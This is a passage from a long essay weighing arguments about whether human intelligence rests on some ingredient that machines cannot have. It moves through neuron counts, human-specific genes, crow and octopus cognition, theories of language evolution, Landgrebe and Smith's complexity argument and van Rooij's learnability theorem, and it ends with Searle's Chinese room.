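The figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men, which only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. He found one other study that used the method on whole human brains. It examined five elderly women and gave an average between 61 and 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1.29 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel's rule predicts about 81 billion neurons for a primate brain of that weight, so the second study's average of 67 billion is about 17 per cent below that prediction. But the rodent rule predicts only 11 billion, so both sets of human brains still look like primate brains. The evidence has a larger gap for great apes, whose figures in 2009 were inferred from cell counts in the cerebellums of orangutans and one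 gorilla.

Herculano-Houzel also thinks the number of neurons largely explains what an animal can do. People have about three times as many as gorillas, and she suggests that the benefits of extra neurons could grow much faster than their number. Elephants seem less of a problem for this view since *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported that 251 billion of an African elephant's 257 billion neurons were in the cerebellum, leaving about 6 billion for everything else. Whales may be a harder case. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the number of cortical neurons in whales and elephants at 6 to 11 billion, but in 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated about 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human figure. If they were right, the number of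 cortical neurons can't be the whole explanation.

Cell counts also don't measure how neurons are connected. Two computers with the same number of transistors can do very different things, and a human brain could have the expected number of neurons but connect them in a way no other brain does.

### Human genes and human cells

Humans have genes that no other living animal has, and biologists know roughly what some of them do. One of the best studied, ARHGAP11B, began about five million years ago as an incomplete copy of an older gene, and a later change to a single letter of its DNA gave its protein a new ending. In 2015 Marta Florio and colleagues found that the gene causes the cells that produce cortical neurons to multiply. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues inserted it into marmoset foetuses, and the monkeys' cortex grew larger and more folded than normal.

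ARHGAP11B is therefore unique to humans and probably contributed to human intelligence, but it does so by increasing the number of cells. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor*, a hypothesis from 2014, similarly proposes that the brains of monkeys, apes and people grew because they gained more copies of a short protein segment, which would make the human difference one of quantity. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, the human brain has its size and structure mainly because the fast growth of the foetal brain continues into infancy, and changes in the activity of a few regulating genes were enough to cause this.

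Some claims about uniquely human cells have not lasted. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reported in 2005 that large spindle-shaped neurons, found in areas involved in making decisions under uncertainty, were unique to apes and humans. By 2009 other researchers had found them in whales and elephants. In 2022 Shaojie Ma and colleagues compared more than 600,000 cells from the prefrontal cortex of humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets. They found most cell types in all four species, though the same type often used its genes differently in humans. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* says that primates share almost all their brain cell types with mice, but that species still differ enough to make results in mice an unreliable guide to human medicine.

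Human neurons may have some unusual abilities. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from slices of human cortex and found a previously undescribed kind of electrical impulse in the neurons' branches. It is strongest when the input is just large enough to trigger it and weaker when the input is larger. A single branch could therefore respond when either of two inputs is active but not when both are, a task that researchers had thought required a network of neurons. Finding this in human cells doesn't show that apes lack it. Computers also do this task all the time, since it is a basic operation of digital circuits, called "exclusive or".

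### Crows, ravens and octopuses

Several animals only distantly related to humans seem to plan and use tools, which suggests that these abilities don't depend on something found only in the human line. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues placed food out of reach of eight New Caledonian crows and gave them short pieces that could be joined together. Four of the birds joined pieces into longer tools without any training, and one made tools from three or four pieces.

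Ravens can choose a tool hours before they need it, which is good evidence of flexible learning but weaker evidence that they imagine the future. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens that a certain stone would release food from a box. They then took the box away and let each bird choose one object from a tray. The ravens usually chose the stone, even when the box would not return for 17 hours. They may have been planning, but in 2018 Johan Lind showed that a simulated learner with no foresight could make similar choices if it had learned to assign a high value to objects that had previously led to food.

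Octopuses are much more distant relatives. Each has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto let octopuses watch a trained octopus attack either a red or a white ball, and the watchers then mostly attacked the same colour. This was surprising because octopuses live mainly alone and never meet their parents.

Birds have far more neurons than the size of their brains suggests. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that a raven's brain weighs about 14 grams but has about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. A capuchin monkey's brain is nearly four times as heavy but has 1.1 billion neurons in its cortex.

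### Similar circuits built in different ways

Birds have no neocortex, the layered sheet that handles most complex processing in mammals. But sensory signals follow a similar path in birds and mammals. The thalamus, deep in the brain, relays them to one group of neurons. A second group combines them, and a third sends the results to other parts of the brain. Birds and mammals may have inherited this circuit from their last common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago, or evolved it separately.

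To find out which, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared developing brains in chicks, mice and geckos in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (*Science*, 2025). They injected a chemical that marks newly formed neurons, then checked where those neurons ended up and which genes they used. In one of the main chick circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, but in mice other cortical neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse cortex combine signals, whereas the last to form in the corresponding part of the chick brain don't join the circuit. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryo's brain. The team concluded that birds and mammals evolved their circuits separately.

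This conclusion assumes that an inherited circuit would still develop in the inherited way, which some biologists dispute. Two other papers published in *Science* that year found more in common between birds and mammals. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, report that the bird pallium shares most of its inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, with the mammalian pallium, while many of its excitatory neurons have diverged. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compares the stretches of DNA that switch genes on, and finds that excitatory neurons in one part of the chicken's forebrain most closely resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found some of this resemblance too. Birds and mammals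 therefore seem to have inherited some of the same parts and assembled them differently.

Observation selection effects can't easily explain why crows and octopuses are clever, so their evolution is good evidence that problem-solving and tool use don't require a mammalian cortex or any ingredient found only in the human line. It doesn't show the same about human-level intelligence, because no crow or octopus has come close to it. Shulman suggests that the ancestor these animals share with people may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. If the 2025 studies are right, any such advantage lay in the shared cells, or in something even older, because those cells are arranged differently in birds and mammals.

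### Whether language began with one mutation

Language is the most obvious candidate for something that people have and other animals lack. In *Why Only Us* (2016), the computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky argue that language rests on a single mental operation they call Merge, which takes two items and forms a set from them. Merging "the" and "apples" gives {the, apples}, and merging "ate" with that set gives {ate, {the, apples}}. Merge can always take its own output as a new input, so it can build an unlimited number of phrases.

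Berwick and Chomsky think a small genetic change in one person produced Merge, probably within the last 200,000 years. They give three main reasons. Merge cannot exist in part, so it could not have arrived gradually. Objects that suggest symbolic thought appear fairly late in the archaeological record. And a baby from any population can learn any language, so the ability has probably not changed since people spread out from Africa. Nobody else had Merge when it first appeared, so Berwick and Chomsky suppose that it originally helped with thought and not with communication.

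In 2019 Pedro Tiago Martins and Cedric Boeckx called the first of these reasons a fallacy. An operation that is simple to describe need not have a simple biological history, just as a short computer command may depend on a lot of machinery. To use Merge, a brain also has to store words, hold unfinished phrases in memory, and connect the results to sounds and meanings. Merge itself has two uses, which could have appeared at different times. It can join two separate items, or it can take an item from inside a phrase and use it again, as in "which apples did she eat?"

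Bart de Boer and colleagues examined the idea of a single mutation mathematically in 2020. Most new mutations die out by chance, even useful ones. If a mutation increases the number of surviving children by a small fraction *s*, its chance of spreading through a large population is about 2*s*, so one with a 1 per cent advantage disappears about 98 times in 100. A mutation with a huge advantage is much more likely to spread once it appears, but it is also much less likely to appear. When de Boer's team combined these two effects, the most likely history was a moderate number of mutations with moderate benefits. A single mutation is still possible, but the case for one needs evidence from outside evolutionary theory.

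In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine calls so that one call modifies the meaning of another, which suggests that the gap between human language and ape communication is narrower than it seemed. Part of the gap remains, because nobody has seen bonobos build phrases inside phrases. It may look wider now than it did when Neanderthals and other close relatives of modern humans were alive, since nobody can observe how they communicated.

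### Language as a bottleneck

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* proposes a different reason why language might be rare. It compares language with the genetic code, in which three-letter sequences of DNA stand for the building blocks of proteins. A code is useless without an interpreter, which for DNA is the machinery that makes proteins. But that machinery is partly made of proteins, so the cell needs the code to build it. If the code *C* specifies the interpreter, so that *I* = *f*(*C*), and the interpreter helps preserve the code, so that *C* = *g*(*I*), then life has to arrive at a pair that satisfies both equations at once.

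Language raises a similar problem. A word is no use to a speaker unless listeners understand it, and being able to understand it is no use until someone says it. The paper uses game theory to argue that small disturbances may be enough to divert a population from evolving language, leaving it with something simpler. It presents this as a conjecture, and nobody has measured how easily human ancestors could have been diverted.

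If the conjecture is right, it explains why language seldom evolves, but the difficulty lies in starting the system. A child today joins a community that already has words and listeners. Software engineers face a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into instructions a machine can follow. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so engineers write the first version in another language. The paper also connects its bottlenecks with undecidable problems in logic, but only to explain why a simple search may not find a working code and interpreter. That wouldn't prevent a computer from running a pair that somebody had already found.

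### What a unique mutation could produce

If Berwick and Chomsky are right that one mutation separates people from every other animal, Merge would meet the first condition for a special ingredient, since human brains have it, and perhaps the second, if general intelligence depends on it. It would clearly fail the third, that no machine could have it, because forming a set from two items takes one line of code. Berwick and Chomsky themselves describe language as a computational system. They are much less sure where the word-like concepts that Merge combines came from. A sceptic could look for the ingredient in those concepts instead, but would need a reason to think that no machine could have them.

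The same applies to mutations in general. A mutation changes a cell's DNA sequence, and so changes which proteins the cell makes, or when and how much of them. The new proteins obey the same chemistry as the old ones. A mutation could produce an uncomputable process only if the laws of nature already allowed one in a warm, wet cell, and evidence for that would have to come from physics. A mutation's being unique to humans isn't evidence for it. For example, the change to ARHGAP11B happened only once, as far as anyone knows, but the resulting gene also works in a marmoset.

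### What culture adds

Much of what separates a modern adult from a chimpanzee is learned after birth. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. People who lived before farming had much the same brains as people today, but none of them could do long division because nobody had invented it yet.

To measure the difference before schooling has much effect, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests in 2007 to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes. On problems that involved learning from others or understanding what they wanted, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about 35 per cent. The testers were human, which may have helped the children, and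 a two-year-old's brain is far from mature. But the results suggest that the early human advantage is mainly in learning from other people.

In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of animals and children a puzzle box with three stages, each harder than the last and offering a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In most groups of three- and four-year-old children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children showed one another what to do, copied one another and shared their rewards, while the chimpanzees did almost none of this.

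A small advantage in copying can have very large effects over time. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *p* of the skills it inherits and invents *k* new ones. The number of skills *S* stops changing when the losses equal the gains, so that *S* = *pS* + *k*, which gives

*S* = *k*/(1 − *p*).

A population that invents ten skills in each generation and keeps half of those it inherits levels off at 20 skills. If it keeps 90 per cent, it reaches 100, and if it keeps 99 per cent, it reaches 1,000. The last two cases differ by only nine percentage points in retention, but one leads to ten times as many skills. Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland found in 2012, using more realistic models, that accurate copying matters more than the rate of invention. A huge difference in what two species achieve is therefore weak evidence that their brains are very different.

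Culture can't be the whole explanation either. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace's team raised a chimpanzee, Nim, among people and taught him about 125 signs, but he never learned to form sentences. Deaf children in Nicaragua had no shared sign language when new schools began bringing them together in the late 1970s, so they made one up, and younger children who joined them gave it a more systematic grammar. Human brains evidently contribute something to language that a chimpanzee's brain does not. Brains and culture also shaped each other. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes the growth of the human brain as the result of many cycles that reinforced one another, some within a single life and others across generations.

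The usual standard for AGI is a well-educated adult, who has spent years absorbing what earlier generations worked out. A theory of human intelligence therefore has to explain how an individual brain can learn things like algebra and written law and occasionally add to them, without having to account for their invention. People have written down much of what they worked out, so engineers don't have to reproduce that history, but they do have to build a machine that can learn from the record as well as a person can. A sceptic who argues that this ability to learn depends on something no machine could have has a stronger case than one who points to everything people have achieved.

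## The claim that intelligence cannot be modelled or learned

Most of the objections discussed so far depend on people having something special, such as a mathematical insight that no algorithm has or a quantum process in their neurons. Some critics claim no such special feature and accept that the brain is wholly physical, but still think nobody will build a machine to match it. They deny that people could do this with finite time and resources.

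Landgrebe and Smith have made the fullest case of this kind. In a review of their book, Simon (2023) calls its main argument original and notes that Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI software company, while Smith is a philosopher. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue instead from a theorem about how long learning takes.

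### Systems that resist equations

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that depend on context, and several forces act at once. Energy keeps flowing through the system, so it never settles into equilibrium, and the range of states it can be in changes over time. A system can be very complicated without being complex in this sense. Their argument has four steps:

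1. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence generates.

Faster computers wouldn't help, because what is missing is the model.

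The second step is a fair description of much of science. But under it, partial models can still work for some purposes, so the conclusion follows only if a partial model could never be good enough for general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith say no partial model could be, because intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working. Their evidence is that brain diseases and psychoactive drugs do serious harm even though they disturb only part of the system. This shows what human brains rely on, but another design might not rely on the same things, just as a helicopter can fly without the fixed wings an aeroplane needs.

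### A gamble that most players lose

The mathematical core of their case is that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many possible histories:

lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/*T*) ∫₀<sup>T</sup> *X*(*t*) d*t* = *E*[*X*],

where *X*(*t*) is some quantity at time *t* and *E*[*X*] is its average over all the possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. If one person rolls it 6,000 times, or 6,000 people roll it once each, the average will be close to 3.5 either way.

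Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters's work on economics. Suppose a player bets repeatedly on a fair coin. Each win multiplies the player's money by 1.5, and each loss by 0.6. The average of these two numbers is 1.05, so the average wealth of a huge crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what they had. In a long game, wins and losses come out roughly equal, so a single player's money shrinks by about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

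| Rounds played | Average over all players | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £100 |
| 2 | £110 | £90 |
| 10 | £163 | £59 |
| 100 | £13,150 | £0.52 |

The average is high because a few very lucky players win enormous sums. After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven has more than the £100 they started with. Anyone who decided to play because of the crowd's average would probably lose nearly everything.

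Yet the gamble is easy to model, since two numbers and a coin describe it completely. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the number that multiplies it in each round is ergodic. In any long game, about half the rounds multiply the money by 1.5 and the other half by 0.6, and someone could learn this by watching a single player for long enough. By Landgrebe and Smith's own definition, a process is non-ergodic only with respect to a particular quantity, so a different quantity in the same process may follow a stable pattern.

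They acknowledge that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems, which they think lack such regularities. If so, their argument depends on that lack, and showing that a process is non-ergodic doesn't establish it. They would need separate evidence that human behaviour contains too few stable patterns for a machine to learn.

### Learning from a past that may not repeat

A typical machine-learning system improves by reducing its average error on a set of training examples,

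*R̂* = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>),

where *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the system's answer to example *i*, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the correct answer, and ℓ measures the size of the mistake. A low average error on the training examples is a reliable guide to later performance only if later examples come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up about as often. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so even excellent results in training provide "no guarantee as to future performance".

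They are right that there is no guarantee, but a system can work well without one. People also have no proof that the future will resemble the past.

Their argument is strongest against a system that stops learning once its makers release it. Suppose a casino running Peters's gamble secretly replaces the fair coin with one that wins 70 per cent of the time. A program that learned the odds only once would keep using the wrong odds, but one that kept track of the last 100 tosses would soon count about 70 wins, which a fair coin almost never produces. Continued learning works only if the rules change more slowly than the program can learn, but a person watching the game faces the same limit.

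Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens (the words and parts of words that language models process) that are absent from the training data. This can't be literally right, because almost any long paragraph a person types is a sequence that nobody has written before. The prediction is more plausible if they mean new kinds of situations, but someone would have to specify how new a situation must be before a failure supports it.

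Landgrebe and Smith make a better point about the universal approximation theorems. These theorems show that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function as closely as one likes over a bounded range of inputs, and some supporters of AGI conclude that a network could match human behaviour. They reply that the theorems show only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it. They add that the theorems assume a fixed function and a bounded range, while the situations people face keep changing. The theorems therefore show that networks can represent complicated enough functions, but not that they can learn any particular ability.

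### Equations nobody has

Landgrebe and Smith give a similar answer to the argument from the physical Church–Turing thesis. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system after a time *t* comes from applying

*U*(*t*) = e<sup>−*iHt*/*ħ*</sup>

to its starting state, where *H*, the Hamiltonian, is a mathematical description of the system's energy, including the forces between its parts. A computer can do this calculation only if somebody supplies *H* and the starting state. Nobody has either for a brain, which also constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings.

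This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the thesis shows how to build AGI, but it doesn't show that a builder would need a description of every particle. Rapaport takes an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who points out that a balloonist doesn't need a description of the atoms in the balloon. A typical hot-air balloon holds hundreds of times as many molecules as the number of particles Landgrebe and Smith count in a brain, but the pilot can fly it with a few facts about temperature, weight and wind.

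A balloon is an easy case because averages describe a gas very well, and Landgrebe and Smith think averages fail for a brain. But averages sometimes work for brains too. A fly is a complex system by their definition, and the very simple fruit-fly model still made new predictions that experiments confirmed, though only about behaviour far from human thought.

### Building without a model

People have often built things they couldn't model. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before physicists had a theory of heat engines. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith's book itself gives steam engines and computers as examples of systems that resist exact mathematical treatment, though engineers build both.

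In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that mathematical models cannot capture the behaviour of complex systems, in which they include all organisms and "all of inanimate nature". Taken at face value, this is much too strong, because engineers model inanimate things such as bridges and computer chips well enough to rely on them. If "capture" means "describe completely", the claim may be true, but then people evidently don't need to capture a system's behaviour to build it.

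The designers of a machine-learning program that plays the board game Go give it the rules, a way to tell who has won, and a procedure for improving its play. They don't need equations that describe a Go champion's brain. The trained program contains a model of how to play Go well, which is different from a model of a person playing Go.

Landgrebe and Smith say that optimisation can't produce an adequate model of a complex system either, even if the model is a huge neural network. But they accept that language models are computable partial models of such a system and produce mostly correct syntax. Nobody had written down equations for how people form sentences, so training produced a usable model of one human ability that its designers couldn't have specified themselves. This shows that a lack of equations isn't always an obstacle, though not that training can do the same for every ability.

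They think practical intelligence is a harder case. This skill guides much of what people do below the level of consciousness, and they say nobody could ever provide training data for it. People can't put much of this skill into words, but a child learns to catch a ball by throwing, missing and trying again, without written instructions. A robot could also produce its own data by practising. Practice might turn out to be too slow or too expensive for many skills, but that would only make the data hard to get. It wouldn't prove that the data can't exist.

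### How brains cope with a changing world

A changing environment is a problem for people as well as machines. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people live among non-ergodic processes, but they say the human brain can respond adequately to them "without any preparation", and they use "intelligence" to mean this ability.

It is hard to see how the claim that intelligence cannot be modelled or learned could be literally true. A driver in Australia who sees a kangaroo for the first time may brake at once, relying on existing knowledge of animals, roads and brakes, and on eyes that evolved to notice sudden movement. In a physical brain, an appropriate response has to come from some combination of inherited structure, past experience and current sensory input. A machine can have counterparts of all three in its design, training and sensors.

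Landgrebe and Smith may mean only that people can handle situations they haven't specifically prepared for. That is true, and it is a reasonable description of intelligence. But people manage it because new situations usually have something in common with old ones, and a machine could learn from the same similarities. When a situation has almost nothing in common with the past, people often do badly too, and AGI doesn't have to do better than people.

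One could resist this conclusion by arguing that the world contains regularities that brains can use and computers can't, perhaps because brains detect them in a way no algorithm could copy. But that ability would be a special ingredient. Rapaport suspects an assumption of this kind, and asks whether people are supposed to have "some mysterious, vitalistic ability" that AGI can't have.

Landgrebe and Smith would reject the word "vitalistic", because they are strict materialists. Still, the ability to respond without preparation plays the same part in their argument that a special ingredient plays in others. They argue that people have this ability, that intelligence requires it by definition, and that machines can't have it. They avoid naming an ingredient only because they don't explain how the brain produces the ability, and their only reason for thinking that machines can't have it is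 that nobody can model it.

### Two kinds of "cannot"

Rapaport's main objection to Landgrebe and Smith's book is that its evidence covers only current mathematics, while its conclusion requires that no mathematics could ever model a complex system.

The book does argue for the stronger claim. It says modelling complex systems would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that leaders in the field, among them the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled out such a discovery. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that prehistoric hunters couldn't have imagined calculus either, but their descendants invented it.

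He also notices that the book comes close to defining complex systems as the ones nobody can model reliably. By that definition, it is trivially true that nobody can reliably model a complex system, but whether human intelligence is complex becomes the question in dispute. Human intelligence is clearly complex if the word instead means having features such as energy flow and dependence on context, but then somebody would have to show that no adequate model of such a system is possible.

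Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that their argument depends on perfection, as Rapaport thought it did. They say nobody can model, exactly or approximately, how even a parrot deals with a new situation on its first attempt. This is a better version of their argument because it doesn't hold machines to a higher standard than people. But it describes what researchers don't currently know, which is the weaker of Rapaport's two claims.

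Rapaport compares the pair to someone who says that people could reach the Moon only by ladder, and that no ladder could be long enough. The comparison works well against the claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. It helps less with the question of whether anyone will build AGI, because people still had to invent the rocket. Rapaport suggests combining machine learning with explicit reasoning about common sense, or raising a machine like a child, but he doesn't show that either would work. He says only that further research may make progress.

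### A theorem about learning from examples

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human cognition is a form of computation, which would mean that there is some program that behaves as people do. They ask whether anyone could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia works under very generous conditions:

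- The examples contain no errors or bias.
- Any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program is certain to exist, and it fits in the available memory.
- The method doesn't have to succeed every time, and the program it finds only has to do slightly better than chance.

In mathematical terms, Ingenia needs a program *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>s</sub>|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

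Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>s</sub> contains the ones a person might show in that situation. The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set. The situation's description has length *n*, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that mustn't shrink too quickly as *n* grows. For example, if there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 10 of them, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and *A* has to succeed slightly more often.

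Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and set out to prove that it is intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case of it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need around 40,000 years to finish the 2ⁿ method.

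Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that computer scientists already know to be hard. The input is strings of *n* binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1. The task is to determine whether a short, efficient program can predict every label correctly or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, given a guarantee that one of these is true.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, even though it sounds easy because the two cases are so different. NP-hard means that a fast method for solving it would also provide fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including many for which computer scientists have spent decades looking for one. Nearly all computer scientists think that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

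The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings, and repeat the whole process many times.
4. If the best program does clearly better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there is almost certainly no perfect program.
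5. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the supposed method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. They call any system that engineers produce in the next few decades a "decoy", which may look human but will behave differently from people in a vast number of situations. They argue that dividing the work into parts wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and join the parts would be a fast way to make the whole. They are mainly arguing against the claim that AGI is inevitable and will arrive soon.

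### Whether the theorem is about people

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof addresses the wrong problem. Van Rooij and colleagues describe AI-by-Learning in words as learning from examples of human behaviour, but their proof allows any examples that a fast program could generate. The strings in the second step therefore don't have to resemble anything a person would do. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still be useless on those strings, in which case the argument would fail at that step.

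He tests the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics describes human behaviour, so the same reasoning would show that computers can't feasibly learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Computers have done this since 2012. The reasoning would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial. An argument that rules out learning these tasks must contain a mistake.

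The proof does show that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples. Computer scientists have known for decades that some functions are easy to compute but can't be learned from examples, and cryptography relies on this. Turing used a small program at Manchester to illustrate much the same point, defying anyone to predict its answers.

A problem can be intractable in general and still have many easy cases. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if no condition mentions more than two items. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to use some fact about human behaviour to show that it is one of the hard cases.

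They do limit the examples to those a fast program could generate, and treat this limit as significant. Guerzhoy replies that the limit still allows endless streams of gibberish that no person would produce. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes people look at have a structure that a learning method can use.

This also undermines the claim that Ingenia's generous conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the real difficulty of creating human-like AI. Although perfect data and unlimited choice of method make the task easier, the method must also work for every possible source, which makes it harder. Nobody has shown that the easier conditions offset this requirement.

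One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that no machine could learn. People can carry out many algorithms with pen and paper, and some produce results that look random to anyone else. Guerzhoy considers a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key used only once. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted messages without seeing the key, but neither could another person, so failing at this would not make an AGI less intelligent than people.

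### Starting with the right assumptions

Any learning method favours some patterns over others, which researchers call its inductive bias. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. Guerzhoy says that a successful proof would probably have to deal with the possibility that some method has the right bias for learning human behaviour. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, gives the theorem with a similar qualification: learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers look for good assumptions of this sort when they design a learning system.

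Children show how much the right starting point can help a learner. Many cognitive scientists accept what *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the Tractable Cognition thesis, that humans can only have abilities that a brain with limited resources can exercise in a realistic time. Children need only a few years of examples to learn to talk and behave much like the people around them. If the thesis is right, they must do this by a feasible process. A machine that started with biases similar to a child's and had similar experiences could in principle learn by the same process, whatever the theorem implies about learning from arbitrary examples.

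Children inherit their starting point from a long process of evolution, though, and engineers would have to find something equivalent. That search might be extremely difficult, and Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find good biases for AGI. He has found a gap in the proof, but he says he hasn't proved that human behaviour is feasible to learn.

### Physical but beyond our reach

Both groups claim only that people can't find the model or program they would need to build AGI, not that physics forbids it. The stronger claim, that no machine could have general intelligence, still seems to require that human intelligence depend on something no machine could have.

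The brain could be an ordinary physical object with nothing that a machine must lack, and people could still never find a design for AGI that works. This is a third position, between the claim that people can build AGI and the claim that the brain has a special ingredient.

The security of this position depends on the obstacle. It would be very secure if somebody proved that finding any workable design would take more energy than people could ever collect. A theorem like the one van Rooij and colleagues offer would also support it if the theorem applied to real human behaviour, but Guerzhoy points out that proving it does would require a precise mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has. An argument from the limits of present mathematics is much less secure, because researchers may overcome those limits.

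The argument also needs an obstacle that stops engineers but did not stop nature, which produces human brains without a model of one. Landgrebe and Smith themselves have remarked that people create intelligence without mathematics when they have children. If intelligence can arise this way, the lack of a model isn't enough to show that engineers will fail.

Someone who holds the third position could answer that evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and that engineers will never have enough time or computing power to make up for this. That might be true, but it is a claim about resources, and it would have to hold for every shortcut people could discover, including copying what evolution has already produced. The other possible answer is that living things can do something no built system could do, which again assumes a special ingredient.

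## Consciousness, understanding and the living body

When people say that living things can do something no machine could, they often have consciousness or understanding in mind. They may be making any of three claims. "Machines cannot be conscious" means that a machine never feels anything. "Machines cannot understand" means that a machine never grasps what its words are about, however well it uses them. "Machines cannot perform as people do" means that there are tasks ordinary people can do that no machine ever will. Only the claim about performance implies that AGI is impossible, because AGI is defined by what a system can do, whether or not it feels anything.

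A column in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, *IAs nunca serão conscientes, diz pesquisador do Google*, describes the industry's promise of AGI, asserts that there is no thought without consciousness, and then reports an argument that AI will never be conscious. A reader could easily conclude that AGI is impossible, although the reported argument is only about experience. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness!* recommends separating intelligence from consciousness by accepting that machines have intelligent abilities while denying that they are conscious.

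Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by level, and only three concern what a system can do with its inputs. Those three are that consciousness requires an uncomputable ability, that no computer can approximate how a mind and its surroundings affect each other, and that the necessary computation is too complex to carry out in practice. The other eleven concern how a system works inside or what it is made of, and none of them implies, without a further argument, that a machine would perform worse than a person.

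It is harder to say whether AGI requires understanding, because the word has two uses. A teacher decides whether a pupil understands fractions by asking for an explanation, setting an unfamiliar problem and seeing whether the pupil notices mistakes. In this sense, a machine that couldn't understand would fail tests that people pass. Philosophers who say that a machine could pass every such test and still not understand must mean something else by the word, and AGI doesn't require understanding in that second sense.

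### The Chinese room

Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980. He knows no Chinese, and he imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program does nothing that he isn't doing. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

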